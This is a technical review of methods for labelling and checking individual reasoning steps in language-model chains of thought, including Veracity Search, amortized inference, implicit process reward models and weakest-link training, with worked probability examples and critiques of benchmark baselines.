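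Despite this result, the reference answer's likelihood may still be useful on its own. Ton and colleagues got 74% accuracy from it on other data. They had fine-tuned their supervisor model to predict answers, which probably made it less sensitive to superficial features of a step.

With the correction, labelling took 16% as long as rollouts and generated 2% as many tokens. The average ProcessBench F1 was 34.6, compared with 27.7 for rollouts. Both scores are low compared with those of current PRMs. The labels were noisiest for early steps, when the model is still far from an answer. Labelling the first step with rollouts instead raised the F1 to 36.8.

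Even a clear drop in the right answer's likelihood has several possible causes. The step may be wrong. It may also be correct but lead towards a method that this model handles badly. Or the model may have favoured the right answer for a poor reason, such as the problem's resemblance to a familiar one, until a correct step weakened that resemblance.

A rise in likelihood can't establish that a step is correct either. In the faulty duck-egg chain, the false equation "14 − 4 = 9" restores the true number of eggs, so it should make $18 more likely. If the likelihood hardly changes, the step may correctly restate the question, or it may be an error that the model ignores when it predicts the answer. A change in likelihood measures how useful a step is to one model in reaching y*.

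### Treating the whole chain as hidden

A statistical model can include a quantity that nobody observes, known as a *latent* or hidden variable. Researchers first applied this idea to the whole chain of thought. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain the model might write:

P(y | x) = Σz P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) studies the corresponding posterior, P(z | x, y*), which favours chains that the model is likely to write and that make the reference answer likely. Computing it exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible sequence of tokens. Hu and colleagues instead train a model to write chains with approximately these probabilities, so that it produces a variety of good chains rather than repeating a few.

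*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, presents a simpler procedure. A model writes reasoning chains for many questions. For each question it gets wrong, it receives the right answer and writes a chain justifying that answer. The model then trains on all the chains that reach the right answer, and the cycle repeats.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, interpret this as a biased version of expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between inferring hidden variables and refitting the model. The bias arises because hard questions get too little weight when the model fails to justify their answers. They reduce the bias by keeping one chain in memory for each question and replacing it whenever a new sample reaches the right answer. On GSM8K, this worked better than both STaR and training on chains written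 by people.

All three methods train a model to write better chains, but none finds the wrong steps in an existing chain. Phan and colleagues set P(y* | x, z) to 1 if a chain ends in the right answer and to 0 otherwise. A chain whose mistakes cancel out therefore counts as much as a sound one. The STaR paper reports that many poor chains pass the check on the final answer when a guess has a good chance of being right, as on yes-or-no questions.

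### Hidden labels on a fixed chain

Kim and colleagues keep the chain exactly as it is and treat only its step labels as hidden. In their model, the text runs in the order question, steps, labels, answer. The probability of a set of labels v together with an answer y is

P(v, y | x, z) = P(v | x, z) × P(y | x, z, v).

The first factor is the *prior*, the probability that the language model assigns to these step labels without the answer as input. The second factor is the *answer likelihood*, the probability of the answer given the steps followed by these labels. The same model can compute both in a single pass over the text.

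This method can label a step as incorrect in the prompt, whereas tracking the answer's probability step by step presents every step as though it were true. The method also scores the labels as a set, so a true step is not penalized for being redundant.

The aim is to find the probability of the labels once the answer is known to be y*. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(v | x, z, y*) = P(v, y* | x, z) / P(y* | x, z).

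The reference answer could occur with any set of labels, so the denominator is the sum of the joint probabilities over all of them. Substituting the two factors gives Bayes' rule for this model:

P(v | x, z, y*) = P(v | x, z) P(y* | x, z, v) / Σv′ P(v′ | x, z) P(y* | x, z, v′).

The sum has one term for each of the 2^N sets of labels, or 8,192 terms for 13 steps and about a billion for 30. The language model has to score each set separately because each label can affect the probabilities of all later labels and of the answer.

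Comparing two sets of labels is much easier because the denominator is the same for both and cancels. The set with the higher joint probability therefore also has the higher posterior. Kim and colleagues' search procedure, Veracity Search, relies on this.

### A two-step example

Suppose the premises are "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat", and the question is whether Fae is a carnivore. The reference answer is "true". A faulty chain has the steps "Fae is a cat" and "Fae is not a carnivore", in that order. The probabilities below are invented. TF means that the first step is true and the second is false.

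| Labels | Prior | Likelihood of the reference answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| TF | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| FT | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| FF | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.37, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The model's prior is highest for accepting both steps. But if both were true, Fae would not be a carnivore, which makes the reference answer unlikely. Rejecting only the second step (TF) makes the reference answer four times as likely, which outweighs a prior that is 2.5 times lower, so TF, the correct set, becomes the most probable.

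Adding the probabilities of the rows in which a step is true gives that step's probability. For the second step, this falls from 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 under the prior to (0.10 + 0.06) / 0.37 ≈ 0.43 under the posterior. For the first step, it stays at about 0.70, so the answer is evidence mainly against the second step.

A strong enough prior can outweigh the likelihood of the final answer. If the prior had been 0.65 for TT and 0.05 for TF, the products would have been 0.13 and 0.04, and the model would still have accepted the false step.

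### Labels before or after the answer

A more obvious way to use the reference answer is to put it in the prompt and ask the model for the labels. The text is then ordered question, steps, answer, labels, and the model gives a probability for the labels without summing over alternatives.

This may not give the same posterior, because a language model computes the probability of each token from the text before it. The probability of labels after an answer and the probability of an answer after labels come from different prompts, and they may not be consistent with Bayes' rule. In the example, the same model could give TT a probability of 0.6 when the answer comes first in the prompt, even though the calculation above gives 0.27. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the two orders as different models.

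The two orders also require different abilities. The model has to produce the right labels itself when the answer comes first, but when the labels come first, it only has to give the reference answer a higher probability after good labels than after bad ones. A model might do this even if it is bad at labeling steps itself. Kim and colleagues use the answer-first order as a baseline, and their search over labels beat it on all three of their datasets.

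### A model with an easier sum

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* avoids the 2^N terms by making a stronger assumption. Its hidden variable is the state of the reasoning after each step, which is valid if no error remains unresolved. A trained network reads the text and estimates two probabilities for step t. The *break* probability α_t is the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and the *repair* probability β_t is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

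g_t = g_t−1 (1 − α_t) + (1 − g_t−1) β_t,

starting from g_0 = 1.

Suppose the first step has a break probability of 0.1, so g_1 is 0.9. If the second step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.5, g_2 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. This accounts for all four possible sequences of states without listing them. A chain of N steps needs only N updates, which are equivalent to multiplying N two-by-two matrices.

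The shortcut works because, given the text, each state depends only on the one before it. In Kim and colleagues' model, a label can depend on every earlier label. The two hidden variables also mean different things. In the duck-egg chain, "Each egg sells for $2" is true in itself, but the state after it is still invalid because the 17-egg error remains uncorrected. The network also needs training on both step and outcome labels, whereas Kim and colleagues can use an existing language model with five worked examples in the prompt.

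### Does the joint likelihood favour accurate labels?

Kim and colleagues' method depends on the working hypothesis that a language model gives a higher joint probability to labels and the reference answer when the labels are closer to the truth. To test this, they scored all 128 possible sets of labels for each chain of seven statements. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the joint likelihood and the Hamming similarity to the true labels, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The table shows averages over 100 problems from each dataset.

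| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| PrOntoQA | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

All eight correlations are fairly strong, so moving to a more likely set of labels should usually bring the labels closer to the truth. But the correlations don't show how often the most likely set is the correct one. Of the 128 sets, 112 have between two and five correct labels, and these strongly influence the correlations. Only one set is entirely correct, and seven have a single mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the most likely set may not be the correct one.

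The test also doesn't show how much the answer contributes. The joint likelihood includes the prior, so a model that judged steps well without any answer would also produce a positive correlation. A separate correlation for the prior would have shown this, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

They didn't run the test on GSM8K, where the relationship would probably be weaker. In the logic and commonsense chains, the errors are negated statements, so rejecting a false statement also supplies the true one: if "Fae is not a carnivore" is false, then Fae is a carnivore. But in a math problem, rejecting "The ducks lay 17 eggs" doesn't reveal how many eggs they do lay, so the model has to redo the calculation before the label can help it predict the final answer, $18.

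### A third label

Kim and colleagues also tried adding a third label to true and false, "unrelated", for statements that are correct but have nothing to do with the problem. They inserted sentences such as "Humans are animals" and "The sky is blue" into PrOntoQA chains. Bayes' rule works as before, but the sum now has 3^N terms, or 2,187 for seven steps.

On 100 examples, searching over the three labels gave a Hamming similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.66 when the model saw the answer and wrote all the labels in one response. The inserted sentences came from a small fixed list and were probably easy to recognize among statements about yumpuses and impuses. A remark about the sky should have little effect on the answer whether it is labeled "true" or "unrelated", so the model presumably distinguishes these labels mainly through the prior.

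## Searching over true and false labels for the steps

Scoring every possible set of labels is infeasible for long chains, so Kim and colleagues search for a good set. Their method, *Veracity Search* (VS), takes the question, the chain and the reference answer as input. It changes one label at a time and mostly keeps the changes that make the labels and the answer jointly more likely.

### The algorithm

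The score of a set of labels v is its joint probability with the reference answer:

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z).

This is the "product" column in the two-step example about Fae. The search works as follows:

1. The program makes a *greedy* first guess. Going from the first step to the last, it tries both labels for each step while keeping the labels it has already chosen. It has the model score each option together with the reference answer, and fixes the label with the higher score.
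2. It picks one step at random and flips its label, which gives a new set v′.
3. It accepts v′ with probability min(1, (R(v′)/R(v))^β). Otherwise it keeps v.
4. It repeats the flip and the acceptance test, 200 times in the main experiment.

The program always accepts a flip that raises the score. It sometimes accepts one that lowers the score, but less often when the drop is large or β is high.

In the two-step example, the products were 0.10 for TT, 0.16 for TF, 0.06 for FT and 0.05 for FF. Suppose the search is at TT, which labels both "Fae is a cat" and "Fae is not a carnivore" as true. Flipping the second label gives TF and multiplies the product by 1.6, so the program accepts the flip. Flipping the first label next would give FF and multiply the product by 0.05/0.16. The program accepts that flip with probability 0.31 if β is 1 and 0.10 if β is 2.

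The greedy guess might reach TF without any flips. When the program labels the first step, the second has no label yet, so the ideal score for each label would add the scores for both possible labels of the second step. This gives 0.26 for "true" and 0.11 for "false". With the first step marked true, TF scores higher than TT (0.16 against 0.10). But the language model only approximates these sums by scoring a prompt that stops at the current step, so the first guess can be wrong.

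With β fixed at 1, the random flips are the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution without knowing its denominator. In the long run, the search visits each set of labels in proportion to its posterior, so it spends 43% of its time at TF. Raising β concentrates the search on the best set, TF, whose share rises to 61% when β is 2 and to 99% when β is 10.

The search can get stuck if it starts with a high β. Suppose the products had been 0.10 for TT, 0.02 for TF, 0.03 for FT and 0.16 for FF. FF is the best set, but reaching it from TT takes two flips, and either first flip lowers the score. The program accepts the better of these first flips less than once in 100,000 tries if β is 10, but about half the time if β is 0.5.

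*Simulated annealing* deals with this by starting with a low β and raising it gradually. People usually describe it in terms of the temperature, 1/β, which falls during the search. Kim and colleagues start at a temperature of 2 but give two different final values, 0.1 in their comparison of search settings and 1.0 in their list of implementation details. The difference matters if the program returns the last set it visited. In the original example, it would then return TF almost every time at 0.1, but less than half the time at 1.0. The difference would matter much less if the program returned the best set it had found.

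### Scores beside prompted judges

The main experiment used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 chains from each of the three datasets, with about half the steps corrupted. Kim and colleagues compared VS with four ways of prompting the same model to judge the steps: giving all the labels at once, taking a majority vote over 50 such responses, labelling one step at a time, and writing out reasoning before the labels. These prompts also contained the reference answer, so VS had no extra information. The table shows the average Hamming similarity.

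| Dataset and model | All at once | Vote of 50 | One at a time | With reasoning | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| PrOntoQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| PrOntoQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| PrOntoQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
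| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

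VS had the highest score in every row. It beat the best prompted judge by 22 to 43 points on PrOntoQA and 24 to 37 points on CommonsenseQA, but by only 5 to 9 points on GSM8K. The contrast between prompting and search was clearest with the Llama models, which were hardly better than guessing as prompted judges on logic and commonsense, yet assigned probabilities good enough for a search to recover most of the labels.

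Some of the gap probably comes from weak baselines. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Qwen3-14B scored only 0.52 when it gave all the labels at once. Half the statements in these chains were negated and the right answer was in the prompt, so a model of that size should do much better than chance. On PrOntoQA, Qwen3-8B scored 0.38 when it reasoned first, so reversing all its labels would have raised its score to 0.62. That suggests a systematic fault, perhaps in how the model wrote its labels or how a program read them.

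The comparison also changes two things at once, since VS puts the labels before the answer and tries hundreds of sets of labels. As in the correlation test, the reference answer's contribution is unknown, because Kim and colleagues don't report a search on the prior alone.

### The "Max is not wooden" example

The paper prints the first three logic problems without selecting them for quality. In one, the statement to judge is "Max is not wooden", and the reference answer is "true". The premises include "Numpuses are not wooden" and "Max is a vumpus".

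| Step | Correct label | VS label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Max is not a vumpus. | false | false |
| 2. Each vumpus is not a brimpus. | false | false |
| 3. Max is a brimpus. | true | true |
| 4. Not brimpuses are grimpuses. | false | false |
| 5. Max is not a grimpus. | false | false |
| 6. Grimpuses are shumpuses. | true | true |
| 7. Max is a shumpus. | true | true |
| 8. Shumpuses are numpuses. | true | true |
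| 9. Max is a numpus. | true | true |
| 10. Numpuses are wooden. | false | **true** |
| 11. Max is wooden. | false | **true** |

Nine of the 11 labels are right, for a similarity of 0.82. But step 10 contradicts a premise, and step 11 contradicts the reference answer, which was part of the input. The reference answer should help most on this last step, since the step can be checked directly against it.

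The search may have got stuck. The labels on steps 10 and 11 support each other, because Max must be wooden if he is a numpus and numpuses are wooden. Correcting only one label leaves an inconsistent set, which may be less likely than the original mistake. Alternatively, the model may have assigned a higher joint probability to the wrong set than to the correct one, in which case even a perfect search would fail.

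In one test, Kim and colleagues let the search flip blocks of one, two or three neighbouring labels together, which would allow it to correct steps 10 and 11 in one move. With Qwen3-4B and 1,000 chains per dataset, the similarity on PrOntoQA rose only from 0.910 to 0.918, and on GSM8K it fell from 0.711 to 0.704. Getting stuck between neighbouring labels is therefore probably not a common cause of mistakes.

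On CommonsenseQA, the similarity was 0.860 with single flips and 0.867 with block flips. The main experiment used the same model and single flips, so its score should also be 0.860, but it is 0.935. The block-flip test may have used CommonsenseQA chains with naturally occurring errors, on which VS also scored 0.86.

### A giveaway word

The corruption method suggests another explanation for the mistakes about Max. It adds "not" to positive statements and removes it from negative ones. A PrOntoQA proof moves from category to category through positive statements such as "Max is a numpus", so in a correct chain "not" can appear only in the last rule and the conclusion. A step with "not" anywhere else must be a planted error. Bad grammar sometimes reveals the error too, as in "Not brimpuses are grimpuses".

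A checker could mark every step that contains "not" as false and ignore everything else. In the Max example, this rule produces the same labels as VS, including both mistakes. It also matches VS on the second printed example, where all 11 labels are correct. On the third, the rule gets every label right and VS doesn't.

How well the rule would do on the whole dataset depends on how many proofs end in a negative property, such as "not wooden". In one problem that the paper prints in full, five of the ten rules about properties are negative. If half the proofs end this way, the rule gets all 11 labels right in half of the five-hop chains and nine right in the other half, for an average similarity of 0.91. The average is 0.67 on one-hop chains, which have three steps, and about 0.82 over an equal mix of one to five hops.

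That is well above the 0.69 of the best prompted judge on PrOntoQA, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for this dataset. VS still does better than the rule, scoring 0.91 to 0.96 in the main experiment. Its similarity stayed above 0.85 even on one-hop chains, where looking for "not" works badly. The model must therefore be using more than the word, but the word could explain a good part of the score on long chains. The same may be true for CommonsenseQA, since Kim and colleagues also corrupted those chains by negation.

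The planted errors also clash with the steps around them. In the Max chain, step 5 states that Max is not a grimpus, but step 7 states that he is a shumpus, which is true only because he is a grimpus. Errors in chains that models write are less conspicuous. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues) reports that early errors often propagate, and that detectors based on language models often miss the propagated errors because the earlier mistake distorts their judgment of later steps. In the Max chain, steps 10 and 11 most resemble such an error. Step 10 is a false rule, step 11 is a false conclusion that follows from it, and VS accepted both.

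### Why arithmetic is harder

GSM8K chains contain changed numbers, so the word "not" doesn't reveal which steps are false. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how small the changes are. Shifting one number by one keeps the solution's structure, so it affects the final answer less than negating a statement does. The model also has to redo the calculation before it can use a "false" label on a number.

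Another problem is that VS marks a false first step as true in two of the paper's printed examples. In one, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, but the first step gives the number of blue bolts as 1. In the other, Josh buys a house for $80,000, but the first step gives the price as $80,001. VS labels all the other steps in these two chains correctly, and it rejects $119,999 where the correct figure is $120,000.

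A checker could catch both missed errors without any calculation, by comparing the number with the question. But both chains continue as if the first step were right. The robe chain halves 2 to get 1, and the house chain adds $80,000 and $50,000 to get $130,000. The reference answer is therefore equally likely whether the first step is labelled true or false, so the search has to rely on the prior.

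The duck-egg chain has the same weakness. Its last two steps both give $18, so the model can take the answer from them regardless of how the earlier steps are labeled. A model-written chain that started with 17 eggs would more often carry the error through to the end. The reference answer would then be stronger evidence of an error, but it still wouldn't show which step was wrong.

Some of the apparent mistakes may arise because a label can describe either a step's truth or its validity. For the duck-egg chain, the paper prints only six predicted labels for seven steps, five "false" followed by one "true". Wherever the missing label belongs, VS must have rejected step 4, step 6 or both. The dataset counts both steps as true, but a judge of validity would reject them. The prompt for the mathematics problems asks only whether each step is "correct", which could mean either true or valid.

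The weakest GSM8K results are also close to a trivial baseline. When the two Llama models labelled one step at a time, they had the same average similarity (0.568) and the same standard deviation (0.096), probably because both gave almost every step the same label. If so, a checker that always gives that label would score about 0.57 on this data, and Llama 3.2 3B with VS scores only about five points higher.

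### Chain length and the position of errors

Kim and colleagues tested how chain length affects performance on PrOntoQA, using 100 chains for each number of hops from one to five. The Hamming similarity of VS hardly changed with length and stayed 20 to 25 points above the baselines. Exact match fell for all methods as chains got longer. At five hops, VS still labelled many chains perfectly, while the baselines did so for almost none.

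They also varied where the errors fell by negating the first half of the steps, the second half, or steps spread over the whole chain. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 100 five-hop chains, with Hamming similarity first and exact match second.

| Position of errors | All at once | One at a time | VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.26 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| Spread out | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.68 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.72 |
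| Second half | 0.68 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.75 |

VS does well in all three cases, and with only 100 chains the differences between its exact-match scores could be due to chance. However, the test doesn't cover errors that propagate, because even when the whole second half of a chain is wrong, each error is a negated true statement rather than a conclusion the model drew from an earlier mistake.

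The exact-match scores show that VS's mistakes tend to occur together. If VS labelled each step correctly with probability 0.963, independently of the others, it would get all 11 labels right in 66% of chains. When the errors in the chains were spread out, it actually did so in 72%. The other 28% had about 1.5 mistakes each on average, which is what one would expect if VS mislabelled both a rule and its conclusion in some of them, as in the Max example.

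When the errors were in the first half of the chain, the all-at-once judge got 86% of the labels right but made at least one mistake in every chain. This again suggests a systematic fault in the baseline.

### Model size

VS generally scored higher with larger models. On PrOntoQA, it scored 0.71 with Qwen3-1.7B, 0.91 with Qwen3-4B and 0.95 with Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, it scored 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75 with the same three models. On CommonsenseQA, it scored about 0.93 with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.98 with Qwen3-14B.

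Factors other than size also matter. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better than Llama 3 8B, which has more than four times as many parameters. On PrOntoQA, Llama 3.2 3B did better than Qwen3-4B. This fits the idea that VS depends on specific skills of the underlying model. The Qwen models may be better at arithmetic, and a search can't find an error that the model's probabilities don't reflect.

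### Which parts of the search matter

Kim and colleagues tested the design of the search on 100 PrOntoQA problems. Annealing worked slightly better than a constant temperature of 1, and it made little difference whether the temperature fell along a straight line or a cosine curve. With a constant temperature of 0.1, the search got stuck, as in the invented example where FF was the best set.

Starting from a greedy guess made the search much faster. On five-hop chains with Qwen3-4B, VS was more accurate than all the prompted judges even with only one sample after that guess. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 100 samples, half the number used in the main experiment.

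Two simpler searches did worse than VS. One flipped labels at random, and the other had the language model propose whole sets of labels and kept the set with the highest joint probability. The model's proposals are only useful if one of them is nearly right, and they don't build on each other, whereas VS can take a set with one wrong label and correct just that label.

### Cost

To score a set of labels, the model processes the labels and the answer in one pass, without generating text. The question and the chain never change, so the program can process them once and store the result. When it flips a label, it can also reuse the stored computation for the earlier labels. If the position of the flip is random, this avoids reprocessing about half of the remaining text on average.

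With Qwen3-4B on one graphics processor, a search with 100 flips, including the greedy start, took 7.3 seconds for a three-step chain, 11.1 seconds for seven steps and 13.1 seconds for 11 steps. The time grew much more slowly than the number of possible sets of labels, which rises from 8 to 128 to 2,048. Each sample took less time than a response from a prompted judge, but this advantage shrinks with more flips.

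Searching is unnecessary for short chains. The greedy start scores two options per step, so with 200 flips VS makes about 214 evaluations for a seven-step chain. Scoring every set of labels would take only 128 and guarantee finding the best one. For 11 steps, the search needs about 222 evaluations instead of 2,048, and the saving grows quickly with longer chains. Scoring every set for the short chains would also have shown which mistakes come from the search and which from the model's probabilities.

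### Errors that models made themselves

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that VS may be sensitive to the kind of errors in a chain and that the errors they used are mostly artificial. They therefore also tested it on chains that Qwen3-4B wrote for PrOntoQA and CommonsenseQA questions, 1,000 from each dataset. These chains had no planted negations, so the word "not" should be a much weaker clue to an error. The researchers used GPT-4.1's labels as the ground truth.

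| Dataset | All at once, similarity | VS, similarity | All at once, exact match | VS, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

These scores are nearly as high as those on corrupted chains, but marking every step true should score well above 0.5 here, because a model's own chains usually contain far fewer wrong steps. If 8% of the steps in the PrOntoQA chains were wrong, marking every step true would score 0.92, the same as VS. Kim and colleagues report neither the share of wrong steps nor the score for marking every step true.

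Exact match has the same problem. A checker that marks every step true labels every error-free chain correctly, so its exact match equals the share of such chains. That share could well be 50% or more, since Qwen3-4B's original answers were right for 71% of the PrOntoQA questions and 74% of the CommonsenseQA questions. The all-at-once judge can't replace this baseline, because its exact match of 0.00 means it mislabelled at least one step in practically every chain, including any that had no errors.

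The labels from GPT-4.1 add some uncertainty. They are probably good for PrOntoQA, where a strong model can easily check each step against the premises. In CommonsenseQA, whether a statement such as "wild cats live in warm places" is true can be a matter of opinion, so a score of 0.86 measures agreement with GPT-4.1's opinion. Human labels for a sample of steps, together with the score for marking every step true, would show how much of VS's accuracy holds for natural errors.

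## Training a step checker without step labels

Veracity Search needs the reference answer to label a chain, so it can't check reasoning on problems whose answers are unknown. A checker trained on problems with known answers can judge new chains without being given the answer. Several recent methods train such checkers with few or no step labels, and they differ mainly in what they require instead.

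| Method | Needed for training | How it checks a new chain |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized Veracity Inference | text of the reference answers | writes all the step labels in one response |
| Implicit PRM | outcome labels | compares the probabilities that two models give each step |
| Weakest-link training | outcome labels | scores every prefix in one pass |
| Reasoning State Propagation | outcome labels, plus some step labels for the best results | scores every prefix in one pass |
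| TIPS | outcome labels | writes out its reasoning, then the labels |
| Unsupervised PRM | only the chains | scores every prefix in one pass |

### Learning from the results of a search

In *Amortized Veracity Inference* (AVI), Kim and colleagues run Veracity Search on chains with known reference answers. They then fine-tune a language model to produce the same labels from the question and the chain alone, filling the prompt's answer slot with "Unknown". "Amortized" means that the computation used for searching, which is needed only in training, is spread over all the chains the model checks later.

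For the main test, Kim and colleagues used Veracity Search to label 5,000 corrupted chains from four-hop PrOntoQA problems, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the labelled chains. One pass through the data on a single graphics processor took 16 minutes for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one, and further passes didn't help.

The models then labelled chains of other lengths. On 100 test problems, Qwen3-8B reached an average Hamming similarity of 0.956 with three hops and 0.955 with five. Asking for all the labels at once without fine-tuning gave about 0.66 at both lengths. The paper's text reports a gain of 15 to 25 points, but these figures give a gain of 29. On five-hop chains, one response from AVI was about as accurate as a search with 100 samples.

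AVI is therefore roughly as good as its teacher, Veracity Search, which scored 0.945 with Qwen3-8B on a mix of one to five hops. A student can even do slightly better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, because no simple pattern predicts them and the student tends to learn the correct labels around them. But it will learn any mistake the teacher makes consistently. In the "Max is not wooden" example, the search accepted a false last rule together with the false conclusion drawn from it. If it often does this, AVI will learn to do the same, and it won't have the reference answer to check against.

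A student can also learn a shortcut that fits the labels, such as marking every step that contains "not" as false. If half the proofs end in a negative property, this rule would score about 0.86 on three-hop chains and 0.91 on five-hop ones. AVI scores higher on both, so it has learned more than the shortcut. Still, its success at new lengths is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shortcut works at any length. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of AVI on 10,000 chains written by Qwen3-4B, but they measured how it affected final answers after repair, not how accurate its labels were.

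### Implicit PRMs

An outcome label shows only whether a chain succeeded or failed, so it contains less information than the text of the answer. A training method has to determine which steps were responsible for that outcome, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, compare several solutions. One is the implicit PRM, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025. It uses two copies of a language model and fine-tunes only one of them. The score of step t is

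β [log P_tuned(z_t | prefix) − log P_original(z_t | prefix)],

where the prefix is the question and the steps before step t, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the tests by Jia and colleagues. A step scores above zero if fine-tuning has made it more likely. The log-probability of a chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the step scores add up to a score for the whole chain. Training raises this total for chains with right answers and lowers it for chains with wrong ones. It never scores steps separately, which is why the PRM is "implicit".

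The weakness is that training depends only on the sum of the step scores. Suppose the steps of a chain with a wrong answer score 0.5, 0.4 and −2.9, which identifies the third step as the error. Scores of −0.7, −0.7 and −0.6 also add up to −2.0, so they fit the outcome label equally well, but they don't show which step is wrong. Training pushes down the scores of all the steps in a wrong chain equally, including the correct ones. A correct step can keep a high score only if similar steps are common in chains with right answers.

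Jia and colleagues trained an implicit PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and got an average ProcessBench F1 of 32.5. The PRM flagged an error in 60% of the clean GSM8K chains and 79% of the clean OlympiadBench chains, as one would expect if training had lowered the scores of many correct steps. More data helps somewhat. With Qwen3-4B, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that F1 rose from 26.7 after training on 3,200 chains to 41.5 after 197,000.

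### A chain is as strong as its weakest link

Jia and colleagues link the outcome to particular steps with the rule that a chain is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. This makes the task *multiple instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups but the aim is to classify their members. For example, a medical dataset may record that a tissue slide contains a tumour but not where. The slide is a "bag", its regions are "instances", and a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is.

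Here the chain is the bag and its prefixes are the instances. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. The checker gives each prefix an error probability p_t, and a *pooling* function combines these into one probability for the whole chain. Training compares that probability with the outcome label.

The maximum is the obvious pooling function, since one bad prefix is enough to make the chain wrong, but it lets a checker fit the training data perfectly by judging only the last prefix and giving all the others an error probability of zero. This works because the last prefix is the whole chain, so its label always matches the chain's. When Jia and colleagues trained a checker this way, its average error probability on 1,024 chains with wrong answers stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. Its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose early in training and then collapsed.

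Their alternative is a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

pooled probability = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(p_s/τ).

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as τ grows, it approaches a plain average. The table applies this to an invented four-step chain whose first error is at step 2.

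| Error probabilities for the four prefixes | Maximum | Pooled, τ = 1 | Pooled, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the last prefix flagged) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.980 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chain is wrong, so the ideal pooled value is 1. The maximum is the same for all three checkers. With τ = 1, judging only the last prefix gives a loss of −ln 0.48, or about 0.74, while the correct answer gives a loss of 0.12. Training therefore strongly favors flagging the error as soon as it appears.

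Training also rewards the checker somewhat for flagging the correct first step, since the third row has the best score. Chains with right answers counteract this, because they contain similar first steps that must get low probabilities. Lowering τ to 0.2 removes almost all the reward for flagging the first step, but it also means that training barely penalizes the checker for judging only the last prefix. The choice of τ is a compromise between these two faults.

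Jia and colleagues prove that if τ is small enough, only the correct prefix labels minimize the expected loss, apart from cases that never occur in the data. The proof assumes that no set of correct prefixes is vastly more common in wrong chains than in right ones. This assumption fails when a problem is so hard that the model always gets it wrong, because the correct first steps then appear only in wrong chains. For such problems, the checker has to generalize from easier ones. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

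For their main test, Jia and colleagues took the roughly 445,000 solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset and kept the outcomes but discarded the step labels. The table shows average ProcessBench F1 scores. PQM (Process Q-value Model) learns to rank the steps within a chain and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The last two methods use rollout labels.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
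|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 |

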